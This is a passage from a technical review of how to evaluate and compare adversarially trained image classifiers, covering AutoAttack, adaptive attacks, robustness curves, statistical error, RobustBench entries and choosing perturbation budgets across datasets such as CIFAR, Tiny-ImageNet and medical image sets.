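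AutoAttack needs more computation for more robust networks, because inputs that withstand one attack must go through the remaining ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted forward and backward passes at the usual L∞ budgets. AutoAttack needed about 190 passes for a network with no robustness and about 6,700 for one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on true robustness and doesn't show how far below it the true figure is. Liu and colleagues found that SDM was about as strong as AutoAttack but that the two together were stronger than either alone, so each must miss some adversarial examples that the other finds.

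### When the attack has to fit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to exploit how a particular defence works. RobustBench lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The table's last column gives the lowest known accuracy of the network that each defence modifies. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the defence |
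|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features and seems to add between one and two points of robustness under AutoAttack. But under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which replaces the suppression step with a smoother operation when computing gradients, all three networks are slightly less robust than they were without it. APGD perturbations computed on the original network were effective against the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. One restart of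 APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square were enough to reduce the measured robustness of k-Winners-Take-All, which passes on only the largest activations in each layer.

Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to defences on which a standard test usually works. The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time, and not run an optimisation loop to produce its answer. A defence needs an adapted attack if it breaks one of these rules, adds an unusual component to the network, or causes AutoAttack to warn that it may be overestimating robustness.

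When comparing budgets or norms on one standard network, AutoAttack and a check for signs of gradient masking are usually sufficient, because the trained models differ only in their weights. The check matters most for single-step training, which can mask gradients even when the network has no unusual components.

### Accuracy curves and smallest perturbations

A test at one budget gives one point on a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. One way to get the whole curve is to repeat the attack at many budgets. Another is to find d(x), the size of the smallest successful perturbation of each image x, and count:

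$$\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

Images that the network already gets wrong have d(x) = 0. The invented example below has two networks and five images, with sizes in units of 1/255:

| Network | Smallest successful perturbations | Accuracy at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

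The curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255. A test at 8/255 alone would show A ahead but would not reveal that A fails completely at a slightly larger budget.

The robustness curves of real networks trained with different budgets can cross. In Hou and Liu's PGD tests, the curves of ResNet-18s trained at 4/255 and 8/255 cross just below a test budget of 4/255. A comparison of training budgets should therefore cover several test budgets, including some above the largest training budget.

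Scionis and colleagues built their evaluation on minimum-norm attacks, which search for d(x) directly. Their version of APGD uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and takes that estimate as its starting radius. It then shrinks the radius each time it finds an adversarial example and expands it otherwise. Like any attack, it can miss a smaller perturbation, so the measured d(x) is an upper bound on the true distance, and the resulting curve is an upper bound on the true curve.

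They combined several such attacks and divided a fixed number of forward and backward passes among them. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. With 12,000 passes, their L2 attacks were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the usual perturbation budgets, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. Under L∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

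AutoAttack seems to overstate slightly how well L∞ training transfers to L2. For the 11 CIFAR-10 networks that were trained under L∞ and have some L2 robustness, the new attacks lowered accuracy under L2 at 0.5 to between 0.1 and 1.5 points below AutoAttack's figure. They did not lower it below that figure for the four L2-trained networks. The bias is small compared with the differences between training norms, but it could matter when two networks have similar robustness.

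Changing the test budget under L2 moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together had 58.9% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for a network trained under L∞ with synthetic images, but at larger budgets their order reversed. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed order at budgets above the usual one. With 1,000 images, some of the smaller moves may also be noise.

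One way to rank networks without choosing a budget is to divide the area under each network's curve by the area for an ideal network. For each image, the ideal network has the largest d(x) of any network in the comparison. On this measure, the network trained on three norms scores 60.4% under L2, slightly above the L∞-trained network's 59.5%, although it is 12 points behind at a budget of 0.5. The area gives weight to large budgets that a user may not care about, so it should be reported with the curve. Adding a network to the comparison can also change the scores.

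Comparing curves can also save computation. Extra passes can only lower a measured curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the new network is worse at every budget and needs no further testing.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a network has robust accuracy p on n test images. The standard error from the choice of images is

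$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 50%, measured on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If two networks near 50% were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.7 points.

Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because most images are easy or hard for both. The difference in accuracy depends only on the images where the networks disagree. If, out of n images, only network A withstands the attack on b and only network B on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With b = 480, c = 420 and n = 10,000, the difference is 0.6 points and its standard error is 0.3 points. If the networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error would be larger than this difference.

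Pan's measurements suggest that this example is realistic. He compared which of 500 images survived AutoAttack on 16 networks that had not collapsed, and the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.82. If that figure compares survive-or-fail results, two networks at 50% accuracy would disagree on about 9% of images, or 900 out of 10,000. The correlation for a collapsed network was 0.39, so an unusual pattern of surviving images is another warning sign.

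These standard errors apply to two particular networks. A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between seeds, which can be far larger. The standard deviations of AutoAttack accuracy across FastAT's three CIFAR-10 seeds were:

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 0.18 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 |
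| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 5.33 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 |

The 2.7-point gap between averaged PGD and N-FGSM is about eleven times its standard error over seeds. The 0.4-point gap between averaged PGD and NuAT is about three times its standard error, which is only borderline evidence with three seeds each. For ELLE, a single-step method that penalises a non-linear loss, the average probably includes a collapsed run, since two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures.

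Detecting rare collapses takes many more runs. Pan saw no collapses in four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset, but he notes that, at 95% confidence, the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Ruling out a rate above 10% at the same confidence would take 29 runs without a collapse.

### What RobustBench can and cannot show

RobustBench ranks published networks by robust accuracy at fixed budgets. In its April 2026 standings for CIFAR-10 under L∞ at 8/255, the best entry is a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. In the May 2026 standings for L2 at 0.5, the best entry is a WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), with 95.54% clean and 84.97% robust accuracy.

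These figures show what is achievable, but not which training choices are responsible. For example, the leaderboard lists 43.2% for the single-step training of Wong and colleagues and 44.0% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The 0.8-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of the number of attack steps, because Wong and colleagues used an 18-layer network and Mądry and colleagues used a much larger one. Another entry with the same 18-layer architecture reaches 58.5% with 100 million synthetic images.

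Pan and Yao add that very large synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robust accuracy. The leaderboard also doesn't help readers choose a training budget, since it tests every L∞ network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and has no column for the budget used in training.

Pairs of entries by the same group are more informative about the norm. Each row below compares networks of the same architecture from one project, with each network's robust accuracy measured under its own training norm:

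| Network | L∞: clean | L∞: robust at 8/255 | L2: clean | L2: robust at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues, no extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| ResNet-50, MadryLab | 87.03% | 49.25% | 90.83% | 69.24% |

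The L2-trained networks have 2.3 to 5.6 points higher clean accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' two pairs, extra images shrink that advantage from 5.6 points to 3.6. But L2 at 0.5 is the less demanding budget. The leaderboard lacks entries trained at several budgets in each norm, so the effects of norm and budget can't be separated.

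## Carrying a comparison from one dataset to another

In Hou and Liu's experiments, adversarially training a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 instead of training it on clean images lowers clean accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19.8 points on CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain 60,000 small colour photographs and differ mainly in their number of classes. Training at the same ε can therefore be much harder on one dataset than on another.

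### What changes when ε stays the same

With more classes, an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for, and the nearest one is usually closer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has 500 per class while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Comparing the two datasets therefore cannot separate the effect of more classes from the effect of fewer examples per class. Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, also has 500 training images per class. Comparing it with CIFAR-100 changes the resolution and the number of classes but not the number of examples per class.

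Resolution affects the L2 and L∞ norms differently. Suppose we double an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and copy a perturbation the same way. Its L∞ norm stays the same, but its L2 norm doubles because there are four times as many squared changes to sum. An L2 budget of 0.5 at 32 pixels thus corresponds to 1.0 at 64 pixels and 3.5 at 224. The L∞ budget needs no conversion, but the attacker can now change the four copies separately, so the same ε allows more possible perturbations.

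The effect of a given ε also depends on the images' contrast. Halving an image's contrast halves the differences between its pixel values, so a fixed ε becomes twice as large relative to them. MNIST digits are nearly black and white and can tolerate large changes, but a medical scan may not if the diagnosis depends on faint shading.

### The usual budgets and where they came from

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images per class | Usual L∞ budget | Usual L2 budget |
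|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | about 6,000 | 0.3 | 2 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | about 7,300 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 5,000 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 500 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 500 | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | about 1,300 | 4/255 | 3 |

Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and later papers kept these budgets so their results would be comparable. The 8/255 budget for SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet seems to come from CIFAR-10. ImageNet budgets took longer to settle. In 2019, Balaji and colleagues still trained at 16/255, while MadryLab published networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. RobustBench then adopted 4/255. MadryLab also used the L2 budgets of 0.5 and 3.

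Budgets vary even for very similar images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained ten-class neural networks at 8/255 on FashionMNIST (clothing), 16/255 on KMNIST (Japanese characters) and 24/255 on QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). All three datasets contain greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The QMNIST budget is less than a third of the 0.3 customary on MNIST, although both datasets contain handwritten digits.

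### Applying ε on the wrong scale

Most training code normalises images before the network sees them. It subtracts the dataset's mean μ from each pixel value x and divides by the standard deviation σ, separately for each colour channel:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A change of ε in z is a change of only σε in x. On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.25 in each channel, so an attack that adds 8/255 to the normalised values changes the actual pixels by only 2/255. Hou and Liu's results for the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 show how much this and similar mistakes could inflate a PGD-20 test:

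| Treatment of the images | Actual pixel change at a nominal 8/255 | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 43.1% |
| Values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | 4/255 | 65.7% |
| Values normalised with σ = 0.25 | 2/255 | 75.8% |
| Values from 0 to 255 | 0.03/255 | about 84%, the clean accuracy |

The mistake is harder to notice when training uses the same wrong budget as testing. A network trained and tested at 2/255 reaches 91.1% clean and 79.3% robust accuracy, which would look like a large advance at 8/255.

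Under L∞, the correct budget on the normalised scale is ε/σ for each channel, and the attack must clip each value to the range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 instead would erase everything darker than the mean. Under L2, dividing ε by a single number is not exact because σ differs between channels. Making normalisation the first layer of the network is safer because the attack then always works on pixel values from 0 to 1. To check any of these methods, one can convert a batch of attacked images back to pixel values and measure the largest change, which should be almost exactly 8/255 for an L∞ attack at 8/255.

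### Setting a budget for a new dataset

A conventional budget makes results comparable with published ones, but convention is a weak reason for choosing a budget for a new kind of data. Mouton and colleagues used 4/255 on medical images because it is common for images in general, then repeated the experiments at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks had slightly lower clean accuracy at the larger budget, but the conclusions stayed the same. When the first budget is a guess, repeating the experiment at a second one is an easy way to check whether the conclusions depend on it.

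A more direct method is to have someone who knows the data look at images altered by different amounts and pick the largest budget at which the correct label never changes. The altered images have to come from an attack, because random noise rarely changes just the details that distinguish the classes. This gives an upper limit on the budget but doesn't show how large real attacks will be.

**The distance between classes** gives an upper limit on the budget that requires no human judgement. The limit is half the smallest L∞ distance between two images with different labels. The usual budget is about 81% of this limit on MNIST, 67% on SVHN and 30% on CIFAR-10, by Yang and colleagues' measurements. A budget of 8/255 is therefore much closer on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 to the point where classes can meet. The limit depends on the closest pair in the dataset, so a single mislabelled image can make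 it far too small.

**A target success rate** ties the budget to the damage an attack does. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, applied this idea to six datasets of tables and measurements, for which no customary budgets existed. They defined the success rate as the share of accuracy that an attack of size ε removes:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

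They then looked for the ε at which η is 10%. They chose a low target because detectors are likely to flag larger perturbations. Their algorithm trains an ordinary random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), attacks the test inputs at a first guess of ε, and computes η. It uses the result to adjust ε, and repeats until η is within two percentage points of the target. It also stores the smallest successful perturbation for each input, so later rounds attack only the inputs whose outcome is still unknown.

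On a dataset of wine measurements, the algorithm settled on 0.05. A forest trained later in the study had 97% clean accuracy and 86% robust accuracy at that budget, so

$$\eta(0.05) = 1 - \frac{0.86}{0.97} \approx 0.11$$

which is close to the target. On a dataset of card fraud, the algorithm chose a budget of only 0.00015, about 400 times smaller than the largest of the six. There, the later forest fell from 77% to 10% accuracy, a success rate of 87%. The two forests had different settings, and Gerlach and colleagues found that deeper trees tend to be vulnerable to smaller changes on large or complex datasets. A budget chosen this way therefore describes a particular model as well as the data.

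A 10% target gives tiny budgets for undefended image networks. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, PGD at 1/255 already removes 39% of an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy. By linear interpolation, it would remove 10% at about a quarter of that budget, which is too small to be of much interest.

The formula is more useful for comparing difficulty between datasets. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 loses 49% of its accuracy to attacks of that size. The corresponding CIFAR-100 network loses the same share at about 5.8/255, again estimated by interpolation. Someone who wants an equally demanding test on CIFAR-100 could therefore start near 6/255.

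### What each budget costs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

Hou and Liu repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on two harder datasets. These are the ResNet-18 results under PGD-20, with the best figure in each column for each dataset in bold:

| Dataset | Training budget | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | **75.42%** | 32.27% | 5.20% | 0.27% | 0.01% |
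| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 69.83% | **57.94%** | 44.98% | 24.15% | 5.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 66.11% | 57.53% | **48.79%** | 31.39% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 61.08% | 54.08% | 47.07% | 34.30% | 15.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 55.62% | 50.18% | 44.94% | **35.20%** | **20.10%** |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | **60.40%** | 35.29% | 5.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 60.23% | **52.95%** | 47.03% | 36.28% | 7.23% |
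| Tiny-ImageNet | 2/255 | 58.17% | 52.67% | **48.21%** | 41.35% | 21.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | 55.44% | 51.36% | 47.94% | **42.58%** | 33.46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 51.50% | 48.24% | 45.77% | 41.87% | **36.76%** |

On CIFAR-10, the first increases in the training budget gain ten points of robust accuracy at 8/255 for each point of clean accuracy lost. On CIFAR-100, every increase, including the first, gains only 0.8 to 1.5 robust points per clean point lost. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 raises overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 only if an attacker alters more than 57% of inputs, compared with 40% on CIFAR-10.

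On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training at 1/255 barely lowers clean accuracy, and training at 8/255 lowers it by only 8.9 points. This would make a 200-class dataset easier to defend than CIFAR-10, which is hard to believe.

The asymmetry between training above and below the test budget does carry over. On both datasets and both architectures, training at twice the test budget lowers robust accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and in several cases raises it. Training at half the test budget lowers robust accuracy by 1.2 to 6.4 points.

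A result on one dataset can fail to carry over to another. The network that takes ε as an extra input beat every fixed-budget network on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, but on Tiny-ImageNet its wide version scored 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for fixed training.

### Which training methods keep their rank

Pan and Yao ran their benchmark on the same three datasets, with PreActResNet-18 instead of ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and each method's rank among the 20 methods that they tested on all three:

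| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% (1st) | 26.9% (1st) | 19.8% (2nd) |
| NuAT | 50.1% (2nd) | 14.4% (20th) | 10.2% (20th) |
| LIET | 50.0% (3rd) | 26.6% (2nd) | 19.9% (1st) |
| GAT | 49.2% (8th) | 22.1% (12th) | 11.3% (18th) |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% (12th) | 24.9% (joint 10th) | 18.8% (8th) |
| PGD | 44.3% (16th) | 21.4% (14th) | 17.0% (13th) |
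| FGSM | 37.3% (19th) | 16.6% (19th) | 14.9% (15th) |
| ELLE | 32.5% (20th) | 21.2% (16th) | 18.8% (7th) |

They conclude that the rankings are broadly preserved, which is true of most methods but not all. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet is only 0.43, but it rises to 0.94 when NuAT, GAT, ELLE and FGSM-PCO, another single-step method, are excluded. CIFAR-100 is a better guide to Tiny-ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.84 over all 20 methods.

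NuAT may fall from second place to last because its penalty weight doesn't suit datasets with many classes. Teymourian and colleagues write that the usual weight of 4 works for about ten classes but that training collapses with more, so they reduced it to 1 for those datasets. Pan and Yao do not report their weight in their paper, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The form of NuAT's penalty makes it plausible that a fixed weight could have a much stronger effect on a network with many classes. The penalty is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a table of differences between clean and attacked outputs, with a row for each image in the batch and a column for each class. For differences of the same overall L2 size, this sum can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times that size with ten classes, and up to ten times with 100. NuAT's clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was only 26.6%,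 about what one would expect if the penalty dominated the loss.

ELLE moved in the other direction because its CIFAR-10 average probably includes a collapsed run, whereas its three runs on Tiny-ImageNet were almost identical.

GAT and FGSM-PCO lost robustness on Tiny-ImageNet but kept high clean accuracy. Their clean accuracies were 57.3% and 59.7%, well above the 51.4% of plain PGD training, and would have ranked them near the top on that measure alone. Under AutoAttack, both reached only about 11%.

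Other findings carried over well between datasets. PGD with averaging leads N-FGSM by 2.7, 2.0 and 1.0 points on the three datasets, or 5% to 8% of its own accuracy. It takes about 3.5 times as long as N-FGSM to train on each. Averaging improves PGD training on all three datasets, although the gain shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.7. LIET leads averaged PGD by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, about one standard error over seeds, so the two are level.

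### A discrepancy on Tiny-ImageNet

For PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, Hou and Liu report 51.50% clean accuracy, and Pan and Yao report almost the same, 51.37%. But Hou and Liu report 36.76% accuracy under PGD-20, while Pan and Yao report 23.36% under PGD-10 and 22.90% under PGD-20. The number of attack steps can't explain the gap, because more steps should lower accuracy, and the two PGD-20 results still differ by 13.9 points.

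The other datasets help narrow down the cause. The columns headed "kept" give robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Hou and Liu: clean | PGD-20 | Kept | Pan and Yao: clean | PGD-20 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 51% | 85.4% | 46.7% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% | 20.1% | 36% | 59.1% | 25.9% | 44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.5% | 36.8% | 71% | 51.4% | 22.9% | 45% |

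Hou and Liu's robust accuracies are lower than Pan and Yao's on both CIFAR datasets but much higher on Tiny-ImageNet. A generally weaker attack in Hou and Liu's study would have raised their accuracy on all three datasets, so the cause is probably something specific to Tiny-ImageNet in one of the two studies. Hou and Liu's Tiny-ImageNet result is the more surprising one because their network keeps a larger share of its accuracy under attack on that dataset, with its 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10 with ten.

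The rest of their table fits poorly with a scaling mistake as the explanation. If the attack had changed pixels by only a quarter of the nominal amount, the ordinary network should have held up unusually well at small budgets, but its accuracy fell to 5.0% at 2/255, about as low as on CIFAR-100. It is also unlikely that the attack's steps were too short to use the whole budget. Accuracy for the network trained at 1/255 fell from 36.3% to 7.2% as the test budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, so the attack did use the extra budget.

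The anomaly is largest in the networks trained at larger budgets, which may be a sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu's network lost 11.8 points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD-20, while Pan and Yao's lost 2.4. Hou and Liu report no AutoAttack results for Tiny-ImageNet. If their network lost the same proportion of its accuracy there, it would still have about 27%, against Pan and Yao's 17.0%, so masking would have to be more severe than on CIFAR-10 to explain the whole anomaly.

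The two papers do not give enough detail to tell whether the difference lies in the networks or in the tests. Neither gives the step size of its PGD attack. Hou and Liu also leave out the number of training attack steps, the scaling of the inputs and the rule for choosing a saved version of the network, and their paper has no link to code. Pan and Yao leave out the budget, which is probably 8/255, but their code and settings files are public. Running one attack script on both saved networks, with the same test images and AutoAttack included, would answer the question.

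Until then, the low cost of large budgets on Tiny-ImageNet is doubtful. The CIFAR-100 costs are a safer guide to datasets with many classes.

### ImageNet, medical images and text

The usual L2 and L∞ budgets are better matched on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In Kang and colleagues' results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the usual budgets of about 3 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞ reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget is only about half as demanding as the L∞ one. The clean-accuracy advantage of L2 training on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to ImageNet. On full ImageNet, MadryLab's ResNet-50 has 57.9% clean accuracy when trained under L2 at 3 and 62.4% under L∞ at 4/255.

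ImageNet results can also look better than results on smaller images. Zhang and Wang's networks, designed to resist L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together, had union accuracy more than twice as high on a 100-class ImageNet subset as on CIFAR-100. But the L∞ budget was half as large on the ImageNet subset, and ImageNet has more than twice as many training images per class, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean ImageNet is easier to defend.

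Teymourian and colleagues kept the L∞ budget at 8/255 and tested single-step methods on a 100-class ImageNet subset and on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides in nine classes:

| Training | PathMNIST: clean | AutoAttack | ImageNet subset: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

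N-FGSM and SORA were nearly equal at this budget on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST N-FGSM had almost no robust accuracy, while SORA kept 35.5%. SORA's rule for shortening its attack steps was rarely active on CIFAR-10 but was active throughout training on PathMNIST. Without this rule, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of PathMNIST to finer textures, smaller distances between classes and unequal class sizes. They also searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

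Mouton and colleagues trained on PathMNIST and four other medical datasets with TRADES at 4/255, and tuned the settings for each dataset separately. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, the last column rescales AutoAttack accuracy so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 | AutoAttack, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
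| OrganSMNIST (CT scans) | 11 | 73.7% | 67.9% | 65% |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 9 | 76.1% | 57.5% | 52% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 2 | 83.7% | 73.9% | 48% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 4 | 72.6% | 59.0% | 45% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 2 | 74.8% | 64.8% | 30% |

PneumoniaMNIST has the highest raw robust accuracy but only the third highest after rescaling, because guessing already gets half the answers right. PathMNIST moves from last place to second. BreastMNIST has only 156 test images, so its accuracy has a standard error of about four points before rescaling.

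Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points on these datasets, with the largest losses on PathMNIST and OctMNIST. It also raised the OctMNIST network's accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions from 27.7% to 60.9%. Such corruptions may matter more in a hospital than deliberate attacks do.

The two PathMNIST results should not be combined into a curve of clean accuracy against training budget. SORA's clean accuracy at 8/255 is 8.8 points higher than TRADES's at 4/255, but this does not show that a larger budget improves clean accuracy. Mouton and colleagues used a different network and loss, and averaged accuracy over the classes, which lowers the score when a network does badly on small classes.

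In text, a budget may limit how much a word's meaning changes rather than how much the input values change. Hou and Liu trained a classifier of news articles against an attack that replaces words, where ε is the largest allowed distance between the numerical representations of the old and new words. Training at ε = 0.9 lowered clean accuracy only from 94.2% to 93.1% and raised accuracy under attack at that budget from 7.9% to 23.3%. An ε of 0.9 here has no equivalent in pixels, so only the shape of the trade-off can be compared with results on images.

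### Putting results from several datasets side by side

Averaging over datasets can reverse a comparison between two methods. In Pan and Yao's results, NuAT has a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 24.9% over three datasets and plain FGSM training has 22.9%, but FGSM is better on two of the three. CIFAR-10 dominates the mean because accuracies are highest there. Teymourian and colleagues instead divide each accuracy by the best one on the same dataset. By that measure, FGSM averages 0.70 and NuAT 0.68. Neither average shows that NuAT is excellent on one dataset and fails on the others, so the full table should come before either average.

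Researchers should fix test budgets before seeing the test results. On Tiny-ImageNet, Hou and Liu's wide conditional network beats every fixed-budget network by 0.2 points at 1/255 but trails the best one by 17.8 points at 8/255, so choosing the test budget afterwards would allow either conclusion. A good plan has one main budget per dataset, a stated reason for choosing it, and at least one smaller and one larger budget. It also helps to report robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy alongside the raw figures, since this share made the Tiny-ImageNet result stand out.

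For each dataset, a reader also needs:

- the image size, the number of classes, and the accuracy that guessing would give;
- the budget in pixel values from 0 to 1, and the largest change measured in the attacked images;
- the step size and number of steps of every attack, with AutoAttack run on every dataset and not only on CIFAR-10;
- the result of every seed;
- whether each method kept its settings from another dataset or had them tuned again, and with how many trials.

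Retuning a method's settings for the new dataset can change the conclusion. Keeping them fixed tests whether the method works on new data without further effort, while retuning tests how well it can do. NuAT might do poorly on datasets with many classes when its settings are fixed, but do well after retuning.
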